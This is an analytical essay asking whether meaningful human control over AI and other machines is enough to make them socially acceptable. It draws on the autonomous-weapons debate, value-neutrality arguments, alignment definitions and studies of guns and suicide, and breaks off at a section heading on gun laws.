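# Evaluating the social effects of AI machines that are under meaningful human control

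## What meaningful human control is and what it leaves open

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that do part of their work without a person directing every step, such as weapons that pick targets, cars that steer themselves and software that ranks job applicants. A machine meets the standard when its behaviour responds to human moral reasons and people can properly hold someone responsible for what it does. Someone who watches a screen and presses a button has some control over a machine, but that may not be enough to meet the standard.

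The standard of meaningful human control concerns the relation between a machine and the people who build and use it, not the machine's effects on everyone else. A society can understand a machine, direct it and know whom to blame when it goes wrong, and still be worse off for having it. The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) raised this possibility in *AI and the path to envelopment* and called for evaluations of societal impact, meaning judgements of whether a machine's effects on a society, including on people who never use it, make it acceptable. He left open how to carry out such evaluations.

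### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Commons's upper chamber, the House of Lords, that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, responded to British policy of this kind. The group welcomed the promise but objected that it needed spelling out, because a person sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, and that alone is not enough control. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack and listed the minimum requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular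 object as a target, and the expected effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that states still had to agree on a definition.

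That vagueness helped the phrase gain support. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that many states that would not back a ban on autonomous weapons were more receptive to the new phrase. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But the vagueness also caused confusion. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were repeating the phrase without its original object, "individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The difference matters beyond weapons, because someone can control each use of a machine without anyone having considered the combined effect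 of all its uses.

The diplomatic argument continues. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Four days later, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia had kept a UN conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty.

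Researchers have also applied the idea to civilian uses of AI. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work on automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and social media moderation. They add their own example from hiring, in which applicants record a video interview, software scores them on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and the employer sets a pass mark. Neither the applicants nor the employer gets an explanation of the scores. A manager who merely signs off on the resulting list formally makes the final decision but has very little control over it.

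### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gives one of the leading accounts of what the phrase means. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it. The process behind that failure does not respond to reasons, so the person is not to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two parts of the theory into necessary conditions for control.

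Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Whether a system meets this condition depends partly on how it would behave in different circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. As an example of failure, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It was tracking the snow rather than the animals, so it would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

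Whose moral reasons count depends on the setting. An automated car has to respond to the traffic rules set by a public authority, and sometimes to unwritten conventions among road users, but it need not respond to one driver's private reading of those rules. So a car that does not exceed the speed limit for an impatient owner can still be under meaningful human control, because it tracks the reasons of the people who made the traffic law. The definition does not settle which people and which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people may accept the condition and disagree about whether a given machine meets it.

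Tracing is the condition that the system's behaviour and effects can be traced to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of it. The familiar example is the drunk driver, who is in no state to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose, while sober, to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the crash would be traced to that person instead. For a machine, the person must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

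Tracing is easy to lose because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same thing could happen with a family car. Its engineers know that the cruise control misses stationary vehicles but consider braking the driver's responsibility, while the driver accepts that responsibility but believes the car can detect anything on the road. None of these people meets the condition. Tracing would hold if one engineer knew about the weakness and also accepted responsibility for its consequences.

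### Envelopment

Tracing requires somebody to understand the machine, which is hard with modern machine learning because even the designers often cannot say why a system produced a given output. Robbins proposes requiring envelopment instead of that explanation, which means confining a machine to a setting in which people know its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used it to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because it does its job inside a closed box built for the purpose, whereas a humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would constantly face new situations. Robbins turned this condition for a machine's success into a condition for its acceptability.

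Robbins's clearest example is an algorithm, called Cortis in the article, that helps emergency call operators recognise a cardiac arrest. Its function is to aid the operator, and its input is the live sound of the call. The output is "true" when the sound matches a pattern linked to cardiac arrest, and "false" when it does not. Its boundary, the range of situations it should encounter, is the emergency line. Robbins does not discuss the training data here, but another example in the article shows why training data belongs on the list. Skin cancer detectors trained mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients did poorly on darker skin.

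Anyone who knows this much can work out the possible outcomes without knowing how the algorithm produces its output. A correct "true" may save a life, while a mistaken one may send out an ambulance for nothing. A correct "false" changes nothing. The worst case is a "false" when the patient's heart has stopped, and Robbins argues that the consequences are then the same as they would have been without the machine.

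That last step holds only if operators go on listening exactly as they did before. An operator who has come to rely on the algorithm may ask fewer questions after a "false", and then a miss is worse than having no machine. None of the five items would reveal this, because the change is in the operators rather than the machine.

Robbins treats envelopment as a precondition for meaningful human control, but envelopment alone does not provide that control. Both Floridi and Robbins recognise that it can also cause social harm. A fully enveloped driverless car would need roads with built-in sensors and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. People who could not afford the new cars might have to make do with crumbling roads while the money went into the new roads. The two Delft accounts overlap awkwardly here, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend separate lanes for autonomous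 vehicles as one way of keeping them under control. Whatever their merits, such lanes would improve control by rearranging a city, which would affect people who never chose to use the vehicles.

### What is left to evaluate

Near the end of the 2019 article, in a section headed "The limits of envelopment", Robbins lists what envelopment cannot settle. The central claim is that knowing all we need to know about a machine does not ensure that the machine will change society for the better. The same passage appears nearly word for word in the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (Robbins, 2021), where the main addition is a sentence on drones.

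Robbins uses guns as an example. We know how guns work, what goes in and what comes out, and Robbins grants that they are under meaningful human control. But guns give people new choices. Despite that control, the ability to kill quickly and easily has led to situations like the one in the United States, where guns harm and kill too many people. Robbins would prefer a world without these choices, and notes that many countries have removed them by law. A sentence added in the thesis mentions similar arguments others have made against human-controlled drones, on the basis that they lower the barrier to war and killing. Robbins adds that other machines, perhaps many, could turn out to be "unacceptable for their societal impact despite meaningful human control".

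Robbins makes a weak claim and a strong one in this passage. The weak claim is that control does not guarantee a good effect on society, and one plausible example is enough to support it. The strong claim is that some well-controlled machines are unacceptable because of what they do to a society. Supporting it requires evidence that the machine causes the harm and a standard for how much harm is too much, given what people gain from the machine. Robbins supplies neither. The passage on guns contains no figures, cites no study, and does not weigh the reasons people have for wanting a gun.

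Robbins separates four questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the machine's function is acceptable, since people could know everything about a system whose function is to create a superbug and that function would still be unacceptable. The second is whether the machine works, because an enveloped machine may still be "spectacularly bad" at its task. The third is whether it is under meaningful human control, which a machine may lack even if its function is acceptable and it performs well. The fourth is how the machine affects society. This question would still be open for the cardiac arrest algorithm even if it had an acceptable function, performed well and was under meaningful human control.

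On the fourth question, Robbins concludes that such evaluations will be critical but that the arguments in the thesis do not help with them. They can, however, save people the trouble of evaluating machines about which they do not yet know the basics.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who developed the theory of meaningful human control, wrote that a system cannot be "morally or societally good" without such control, but that having it is not enough. In their example, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is to blame, so both conditions for control hold, but the attack is still a crime. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise call meaningful human control "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI". They write that it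 does not by itself secure human rights or environmental sustainability, or stop people from knowingly building or running a system in an unethical way. Some of the people concerned can control a system that still produces results society at large finds unacceptable.

Much of this concerns people who control a machine and use it for bad ends. Robbins's point is broader. If the mere availability of a machine changes what people can do, or what others expect of them, the resulting harm need not stem from any one person's bad purpose, and identifying the person responsible for each use will not reveal it.

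A broader reading of meaningful human control covers some of these effects. Abbink and colleagues find in the phrase a moral ideal of keeping individuals in control and responsible, and a political ideal of keeping some social control over how technology develops. They also warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car cannot get drunk and a machine with less human control may be safer. On the political reading, a society that lets a harmful machine spread has lost control in an important sense, however well each user handles it. But a society that wants to use such control must still decide which machines to accept and which to refuse, and tracking, tracing and envelopment provide no criteria for that decision.

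## Whether good control makes a machine acceptable

Robbins backed the claim that good control does not guarantee a good effect on society with the example of guns, and did not set out a full argument for it. In steps, the argument could run like this:

1. Meaningful human control is a relation between a machine and particular people: those whose moral reasons it responds to and those who answer for what it does.
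2. A machine's effect on a society is the total of what all its uses do, plus whatever people do because the machine is available. The total includes spillovers, the effects of one person's use on people other than that user.
3. Every use can meet the standard of control while the total is bad.
4. So a machine can be under meaningful human control and still make a society worse off.
5. A society that is worse off because of a machine has good reason not to accept it as it stands.
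6. So meaningful human control is not enough to make a machine acceptable.

The argument that control is not enough depends mostly on the claim that well-controlled uses of a machine can add up to a bad overall effect. A whole can lack a quality that each of its parts has, but this shows only that such an effect is conceivable. Anyone who thinks control is enough can fairly ask how the harm would arise if the people in control understand the machine and mean no harm.

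### The case for blaming only the users

According to the value-neutrality thesis, a technology does harm on balance only because its users have bad preferences or are ignorant. Many people outside philosophy take something like this for granted. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who points out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

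The philosopher David Morrow stated the thesis precisely in 2014 to argue against it. In Morrow's version, an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences about its use, or if people with "minimally decent" preferences use it in ignorance. Likewise, it can have good consequences on balance only if people have minimally decent preferences about its use, or if people with vicious preferences use it in ignorance.

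A preference is vicious if others may rightly condemn someone just for having it, such as wanting an innocent person to be harmed. Every other preference is minimally decent. This is a low standard, met by wanting one's children to do well but also by ordinary impatience, a weak will when dieting and an unwillingness to keep making large sacrifices for other people. Only preferences that affect whether or how someone uses the invention matter. For an umbrella, these include wanting to stay dry but exclude a fondness for pizza.

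The clause about ignorance covers cases like thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects. The people who developed and took it may have had decent preferences, but they did not know what it would do.

An example of a terrible machine does not refute the value-neutrality thesis. Even the Nazi gas chambers could count as value-neutral in this sense, because only people with vicious preferences would have built them.

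The basic argument for the thesis covers every possible case. An invention affects the world only when somebody uses it or when others react to the chance that somebody will. A user who knows that the overall effect will be bad and goes ahead wants something bad, which is vicious, while one who knows that it will be good wants something good, which is decent. If the user does not know, ignorance explains the result. The argument does not depend on the kind of machine.

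If only ignorant or ill-intentioned people could make their society worse off with a machine they controlled, control would be very nearly enough to make the machine acceptable. Tracing requires someone who understands the machine and its possible effects, which deals with much of the ignorance. Holding people responsible gives everyone else a way to deal with those who have bad intentions.

### How an invention changes what people do

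Morrow's reply starts from a simple economic model in which an invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where cost includes time, effort and emotional strain as well as money. A microwave oven saves cooking time. The internet makes it less painful to move far away from friends, but also easier to be cruel to strangers. Morrow treats a goal that was impossible before the invention as having had an infinite cost, so the model also covers new abilities.

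In Morrow's example, a theatre lover called Iris lives three hours from New York and goes to her local community theatre instead of Broadway. Then a fast train cuts the journey to one hour each way. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local show is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. Before the train, the six-hour round trip reduces the value of Broadway to 10 − 6 = 4, so she chooses the local show. With the train, the value is 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes to Broadway.

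Iris's option set has changed, meaning the things she can choose and what she would have to give up for each. Her tastes are the same, and the train has not forced her to do anything. In the model, people need not be selfish, because the value someone puts on an outcome can include concern for others.

A machine that lowers costs for its users can force other people to work more for the same income. Morrow takes the example of the mechanical tomato harvester from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The machine was profitable only for large farms, which could then sell tomatoes for less, and this pushed down the market price. A small farmer without a harvester picked at the same speed as before but had to pick more tomatoes to earn a hundred dollars. Many small farmers gave up, although they had never used the machine. This does not make the harvester bad on balance, since buyers paid less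 for tomatoes, but it shows that looking only at users can miss a large part of a machine's effect.

### How decent people end up worse off

Morrow's main counterexample is industrial fishing, which can create a collective action problem, where each person does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Industrial equipment makes it easy to overfish a large fishery, which is hard to do with traditional methods. A skipper who fishes less while the others don't gives up income without saving the stock.

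Some invented figures show how the trap works. Suppose 100 boats share a fishery, and a new net brings the boat that uses it an extra 10 a year. Each net in use also thins out the fish, so each of the 100 boats loses 0.2 a year. The table gives the yearly change for one boat, compared with before anyone had the net.

| | This boat uses the net | This boat does not |
|---|---|---|
| No other boat uses it | +9.8 | 0 |
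| All 99 others use it | −10 | −19.8 |

Whatever the others do, a skipper is 9.8 better off with the net than without it. So all 100 buy it, and all 100 end up 10 worse off than before the net existed. A skipper who gives it up alone falls from −10 to −19.8. In general, if a net brings its user a gain of *b* and costs each of *n* boats *c*, everyone buys it and everyone ends up worse off whenever *b* is more than *c* but less than *n* × *c*. This range widens as the number of boats grows, so a net that does no overall harm in a fishery with ten boats can leave everyone worse off in one with a hundred.

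All of this can happen while each skipper is in control, deciding where and when to cast the net, knowing what it does and answering for the catch. It can happen even if every skipper has studied the table. The basic argument for neutrality rests on the false assumption that a user who knows the effect will be bad must want something bad. These skippers want another 10 a year and would gladly have it without the damage.

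A defender of neutrality can answer that the skippers are vicious because they put their own income ahead of the common good. Morrow disagrees, because morality can demand only so much and people may give some priority to their own lives and families. Morrow adds that even if this preference deserved condemnation, almost everyone has it and nobody can get rid of it. Blaming it for the harm would be like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on how people's bodies react to poison.

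In an essay on Morrow's argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher is less forgiving than Morrow. He thinks a fisher who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame, and that the line between condemnable and merely ordinary choices is hard to draw. That seems right, and it weakens Morrow's case against the thesis as worded. But it does little to support the view that control is enough, because the overfishing still wipes out the fish even if each of the 100 skippers deserves some blame and responsibility is therefore clear.

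Morrow's other kind of counterexample involves only one person. Most people give less weight to a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, often so much less that they end up worse off in the long run. An invention that makes an immediate reward more attractive can therefore change what they choose. Suppose someone values a quiet evening at home at 3, and an evening of piano practice at 1 now and 7 later. If they count later benefits at half their value, practice is worth 4.5 to them, so they practice. If television then raises the value of the evening at home to 5, they watch television instead, although practice would have been worth 8 in total.

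The two problems can make each other worse. As more people stay home to watch television, community meetings become less rewarding for those who still go, so they too have more reason to stay home. Morrow cites the sociologist Robert Putnam, who held television partly responsible for the decline of community life in the United States in the late twentieth century.

Morrow uses fishing and television as illustrations and does not add up the gains and losses from either. Trawlers supply cheap fish, and many people who have no wish to learn the piano enjoy television. The examples are enough to challenge the claim that such cases cannot happen, but they do not show that either invention has been bad on balance.

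Morrow does not conclude that society should police inventors, because the effects of an invention are very hard to predict and few engineers would develop anything new if they expected punishment for what others later did with it. In the IEET essay, Danaher adds that inventions can encourage good behaviour. Cheap monitoring, for instance, makes it easier to enforce agreements such as fishing quotas.

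### Pitt's defence of neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) defends neutrality on different grounds in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. As Heyndels reconstructs the argument, an artefact can contain moral values only if people can identify those values in it by observation. Since they cannot, artefacts do not contain moral values. Pitt takes a value to be someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that moves people to act, and people cannot observe an endorsement in a machine's parts.

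Boaz Miller objected that this definition settles the matter in advance, because it makes values something only people can have. Heyndels agrees, and proposes defining a value as the thing people endorse, such as fairness, rather than their act of endorsing it. Heyndels also argues that a purely physical description leaves out what makes an object an artefact. People make artefacts for a purpose, and others can find out what that purpose is. Anyone who studies a city bench fitted with spikes to keep homeless people from sleeping on it can learn something about the values behind it.

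Pitt's position still has considerable merit. It keeps attention on the people who build, sell and use a machine, and it discourages people from carelessly calling objects evil. Many machines have no obviously bad purpose; a trawl net, for example, is for catching fish.

The positions of Pitt and Morrow conflict less than they appear to, although Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, examine the two as opponents in a single debate. Pitt denies that machines contain values, and Morrow's fishing example does not assume that they do. It requires only that a new net changes what decent people have an incentive to do, which Pitt could accept while still holding that technology is neutral. A society deciding whether to allow the net needs to know what will happen to the fishery, and it can find out without settling whether nets have values.

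### Whether a harmful machine was ever under control

Someone who accepts the fishing example could still defend the view that meaningful human control makes a machine acceptable, by reading the tracking condition more broadly. The people whose moral reasons count could include society at large, which has a moral reason to keep the fishery alive. Nets that empty the sea would then fail to track the relevant reasons, so they would never have been under meaningful human control.

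This reading has some support from people who work on the concept. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to give each system an explicit "moral operational design domain". In the car industry, an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated car can drive itself. The moral version adds what the system ought to do, and includes social norms and the reasons of everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a person can injure someone with a hammer, but that use falls outside the hammer's moral domain.

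People can define control this broadly, but the question then becomes part of the definition and still has to be answered. To find out whether the nets track society's reasons, someone has to work out how they affect the fish stock, who gains and who loses, and how much damage is acceptable, which is the evaluation Robbins asked for. The broad definition also fits badly with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example of a commander who has control of a weapon and uses it to commit a crime.

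Even the broad reading might not cover every case. If a fishery is already past saving, one skipper who stays in port doesn't help the fish, so society's interest in the fish gives no reason to cancel that trip. Every boat could respond to all the reasons that bear on its own trips, and the boats together would still have depleted the fishery.

The narrower reading also makes it easier to choose a remedy. Better training or a clearer display would help a driver who cannot take over the car in time, but not a fishing fleet whose nets work exactly as the skippers intend. This difference is harder to see if both cases count as failures of control.

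One useful idea the objection suggests is that engineers could build nets that lock once the whole fleet has caught its limit for the year. These nets would literally respond to society's reasons, but somebody would have to set the limit first.

### Whether the rules are to blame

Often there is nothing wrong with the net itself, and the fishery just needs a rule. A good rule can keep the benefits that a ban would lose. In the example, each net costs the other 99 boats a total of 19.8 a year. If every net carried a yearly fee of 19.8, nobody would buy one to gain 10. A boat that could earn an extra 30 with a net would still pay the fee, and the fishery as a whole would be better off. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, likewise prefer taxes to bans for activities that people would do too much of if left alone but that should not be stopped entirely.

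But a machine may undermine rules that worked well before it existed. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching people took a lot of labour, governments could afford to do it only to important targets, such as suspected serious criminals. A law against mass surveillance would have been redundant because the cost already prevented it. AI has made it cheap to watch large numbers of people, so societies now need legal limits. The machine made the old law inadequate, even if one can also fault the law for being out of date.

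A fair evaluation has to consider a machine together with the rules that a society has or could realistically enforce. Judging trawl nets by how they would perform under a perfect quota is misleading if no authority can inspect the boats, and so is rejecting them for harm that a cheap, workable fee would prevent.

Rules also tend to lag behind effects that nobody could foresee. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, separates three causes of unintended effects: carelessness, things that people could not reasonably have known, and outcomes that are still open because they depend on later events and choices. AI systems that keep adapting after release are especially prone to the third. Van de Poel favours meaningful human control over how such systems change, for example by keeping earlier versions that people can restore, but does not expect this to prevent every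 undesirable consequence.

### Control by each user and control by society

Another objection to the argument is that the fishery does lack control, but not on board the boats. This objection can draw on *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. This notion is broader than meaningful human control because it concerns whether people achieve their goals and need not involve any particular machine.

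On this definition, it makes little sense to ask whether "we" are in control without saying who "we" are and which goals are involved. Chin and colleagues consider individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as a whole, and one of these can have control while another lacks it. To be in control, a group must be able to agree on goals and revise them. It must also be able to observe what is happening, make decisions and act on them, with enough capacity to cope with obstacles. Its members' own goals must also be compatible enough.

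Each skipper in the example meets these conditions for the goal of a bigger catch this year, but the fleet does not meet them for the goal of having fish in ten years. Nobody counts the total catch, nobody can order a boat back to port, and the skippers' separate goals conflict with the common one. A group can therefore lose control even if no machine takes it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions, all made with AI. The people who send this material may have good control of their software, while the courts and journals become less able to do their work.

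This supports the argument more than it undermines it, since it explains how uses that are each well controlled can have bad effects in total. But a quota gives the fleet control over its future by taking some away from each skipper, who may reasonably object.

Even if society also has control over a machine, that is not enough to make the machine acceptable, because control in this sense is an ability that people can use for bad ends. For example, a government that sets out to silence its critics and reliably succeeds is in control. Even a well-meaning society has to decide what it wants from a machine before it can steer towards it, and that requires judging the machine's effects.

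### Alignment with the operator and with society

The literature on AI alignment, which is about getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to, has a similar division. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to others. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They complain that many definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want without saying who that is.

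In one example, Ted builds software to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias. The software still makes biased choices because it picks up on names, addresses and schools instead. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. It does so, but it also makes them more politically polarised, and Mark carries on after he finds out. Direct alignment has succeeded here, but social alignment has failed.

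Korinek and Balwit also tell a version of the story in which Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and they class that version as a failure of direct alignment. The system and its effects on society are the same in both versions, and only the operator's wishes differ. So we cannot find out what the system did to everyone else by asking whether the operator got what he wanted.

Direct alignment is a weaker standard than meaningful human control. A system could do exactly what its operator wants even if it doesn't respond to moral reasons and no one understands it well enough to take responsibility for its effects. But a system can meet both standards for each of its operators and still harm other people.

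A system can be socially aligned despite some bad effects on others, as long as society would choose its overall balance of good and bad effects. Korinek and Balwit allow that a system may be worth having even though it displaces some jobs, if it creates enough value. Similarly, most societies accept that companies take customers from one another, because competition benefits consumers.

Often there is no such choice to appeal to, because people disagree. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. A society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to save lives and wrong to discriminate against minorities, so a machine that causes deaths and brings no comparable benefit is clearly socially misaligned. People might agree on exactly how much Mark's network polarises its users and how much pleasure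 it gives them, but still disagree about whether it makes their society worse off.

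## What guns and drones show about machines under human control

Robbins supports the claim about societal impact with the examples of guns and human-controlled drones, which do what their operators tell them. If either makes a society worse, people can't simply blame a machine that acted on its own. But a country with many guns and many killings may just be a violent country whose people also buy guns. The most useful studies therefore compare similar people with and without easy access to a gun, or before and after guns became harder to access.

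Much of the best evidence of this kind is about suicide, which Robbins does not mention. According to *A Half-Century Analysis of Firearm-Related Mortality Trends in the United States*, about 48,830 people in the country died from gun injuries in 2021, 54% of them by suicide and 43% by homicide.

### Handgun owners in California

California keeps records of nearly all lawful handgun sales. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) linked these records to the state's voter rolls and death records. The study followed 26.3 million adults who had no earlier recorded handgun purchase. Over up to 12 years of follow-up, 676,425 of them acquired a handgun. The table gives suicides per 100,000 people per year.

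| | Men with a handgun | Men without | Women with a handgun | Women without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By firearm | 44.0 | 6.0 | 35.2 | 0.9 |
| By other methods | 5.7 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| All suicides | 49.6 | 14.8 | 39.7 | 5.2 |

After adjusting for age, race, neighbourhood and ownership of rifles or shotguns, the researchers found that men with handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of other men, and women with handguns at 7.2 times the rate of other women. The yearly risk was still small, at about 1 in 2,000 for male owners.

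Among men, gun owners had 38 more firearm suicides per 100,000 a year than non-owners but only about 3 fewer suicides by other methods, so guns did not merely replace other methods. Among women, owners had no fewer suicides by other methods. This fits findings that many suicide attempts are impulsive, that most people who survive one do not later die by suicide, and that attempts with a gun are far more likely to be fatal. A handgun in the house gives a person a very lethal option during a crisis that might otherwise pass.

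The main weakness is that the owners chose to buy their guns, and some bought them to kill themselves. In the first weeks after buyers could take their handguns home, their rate of firearm suicide was about 100 times that of non-owners. The gap then narrowed, but 52% of the owners' firearm suicides happened more than a year after the purchase, when a plan made before buying is a less likely explanation.

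The study had no direct measure of mental illness, drinking or smoking, so the researchers looked for signs of a hidden difference between the groups. Heavy drinkers and smokers have a higher risk of suicide, but handgun owners did not die more often of alcoholic liver disease or lung cancer. The researchers also calculated that a hidden cause could explain the whole result if, for example, it made suicide six times as likely and was six times as common among owners. The kind of people who buy handguns may well explain some of the difference in suicides, but these findings make it hard to explain all of it that way.

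### Israeli soldiers who left their rifles on base

An army can change its soldiers' access to guns without relying on their individual choices. Many Israeli conscripts took their service rifles home at weekends until 2006, when the army told them to leave the rifles on base. *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy* (Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2010) compared suicides among soldiers before and after the change. The sample was unusually broad for an army study because Israel drafts most young people. About 90% of the army's suicides in 2003–2005 were by firearm, according to a summary in Harvard School of Public Health's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*.

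The suicide rate fell by 40% in 2007–2008. Most of the fall was in firearm suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. This suggests that a change in access to rifles caused the fall, since better morale or better care would probably have reduced suicides on weekdays too.

But the rule was only one part of a wider prevention programme. Shelef, Tatsa-Laur and colleagues (2016), in *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces*, report that the army also placed mental health officers in units, trained commanders to spot warning signs and tried to reduce the stigma of asking for help. They compared 766,107 soldiers who joined before the programme with 405,252 who joined after it began. The men's suicide rate fell from 35.6 to 16.0 per 100,000 a year. The steepest fall came in 2009–2012, several years after the rifle rule, so the rule alone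 does not easily explain the timing.

There were also only about 25 deaths a year before the programme, so a real change on weekdays could have gone undetected. The weekend pattern makes it likely that the rifle rule saved lives, but the 40% figure overestimates its effect if the rest of the programme also helped.

In 2003–2004 Switzerland halved the size of its army, which left fewer guns in people's homes. *Change in suicide rates in Switzerland before and after firearm restriction* (2013) compared men aged 18 to 43, the group the reform affected, with two groups it did not affect. Suicides fell only among the affected men. Suicides by other methods replaced an estimated 22% of the firearm suicides that the reform prevented, so most people who would have used a gun apparently did not switch to another method.

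The Israeli case comes closest to what Robbins needs. The army had trained its soldiers and knew who was responsible for each rifle. The new rule kept rifles out of the soldiers' reach for two days a week, but did not make the rifles easier to control in use.

Removing the rifles also left off-duty soldiers without them if they were attacked. In February 2016 two attackers stabbed an off-duty soldier, Tuvia Yanai Weissman, to death in a supermarket. He had asked to take his rifle home on leave, and the army had refused. Gross (2016), in *Rather than save lives, arming off-duty soldiers could bring greater risk*, reports that the army then reversed the rule and required combat soldiers to take their weapons home. Gross doubted that this would prevent many attacks, since most of them targeted soldiers and police already on duty. Still, a rifle that puts a soldier at risk in a crisis can also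 protect that soldier from an attacker.

Someone who thinks good control is enough could answer that a gun may not be under meaningful human control when the person holding it is in a suicidal crisis and cannot respond to reasons. This is a fair point about some of these deaths, and it makes suicide a less clear example than Robbins might want. But a buyer can be calm, competent and well informed on the day of the sale and reach a crisis five years later, so checking the buyer and the gun at the start would not reveal the risk.

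### Whether guns lead to more killing

Robbins is concerned that guns make it quick and easy to kill other people. A second California study led by Studdert, *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022), followed 17.6 million adults who did not own handguns, some of whom lived with someone who did. Stanford University's *Californians Living with Handgun Owners Twice as Likely to Die by Homicide* reports that those living with an owner were more than twice as likely to die by homicide as neighbours in gun-free homes. They were seven times as likely to be shot dead by a spouse or partner, and 84% of those victims were women.

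This is a spillover, because the people at risk had not bought the gun. The absolute numbers are low. The Los Angeles Times' *California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (2022) reports about four extra firearm killings over five years for every 100,000 people whose housemate acquired a handgun. Associated Press' *New study finds people who live with handgun owners are more likely* points out a serious gap in the study, which is that the researchers could not tell which victims were killed by the handgun owner or with the gun in the home. Some owners may also have bought a gun because someone was already threatening the household.

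Across whole populations, guns are less clearly linked to homicide than to suicide. In *Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality*, Morral, Agniel and colleagues (2024) used estimates of gun ownership from 1990 to 2018 for groups in every US state to see whether ownership or deaths changed first. Among groups that started with the same firearm suicide rate, those with more guns tended to have higher rates later. Over eight years, the rates of the groups with the most and the fewest guns diverged by 1.93 firearm suicides per 100,000 people, about a quarter of the national rate.

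The corresponding gap for firearm homicides was 0.33 per 100,000, with a margin of error from 0.20 fewer to 0.78 more, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The study did provide evidence against one common explanation for the link between guns and killing, that people arm themselves in response to violence. Higher homicide rates were followed by small falls in gun ownership.

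Even the suicide result has a flaw. In groups with more guns, suicides without guns also rose slightly, by about 40% as much as firearm suicides. Guns cannot directly cause those deaths, so something else, such as economic decline, may have raised both kinds of suicide. Morral and colleagues do not claim to have shown that guns caused the increase.

### What research on gun laws has found

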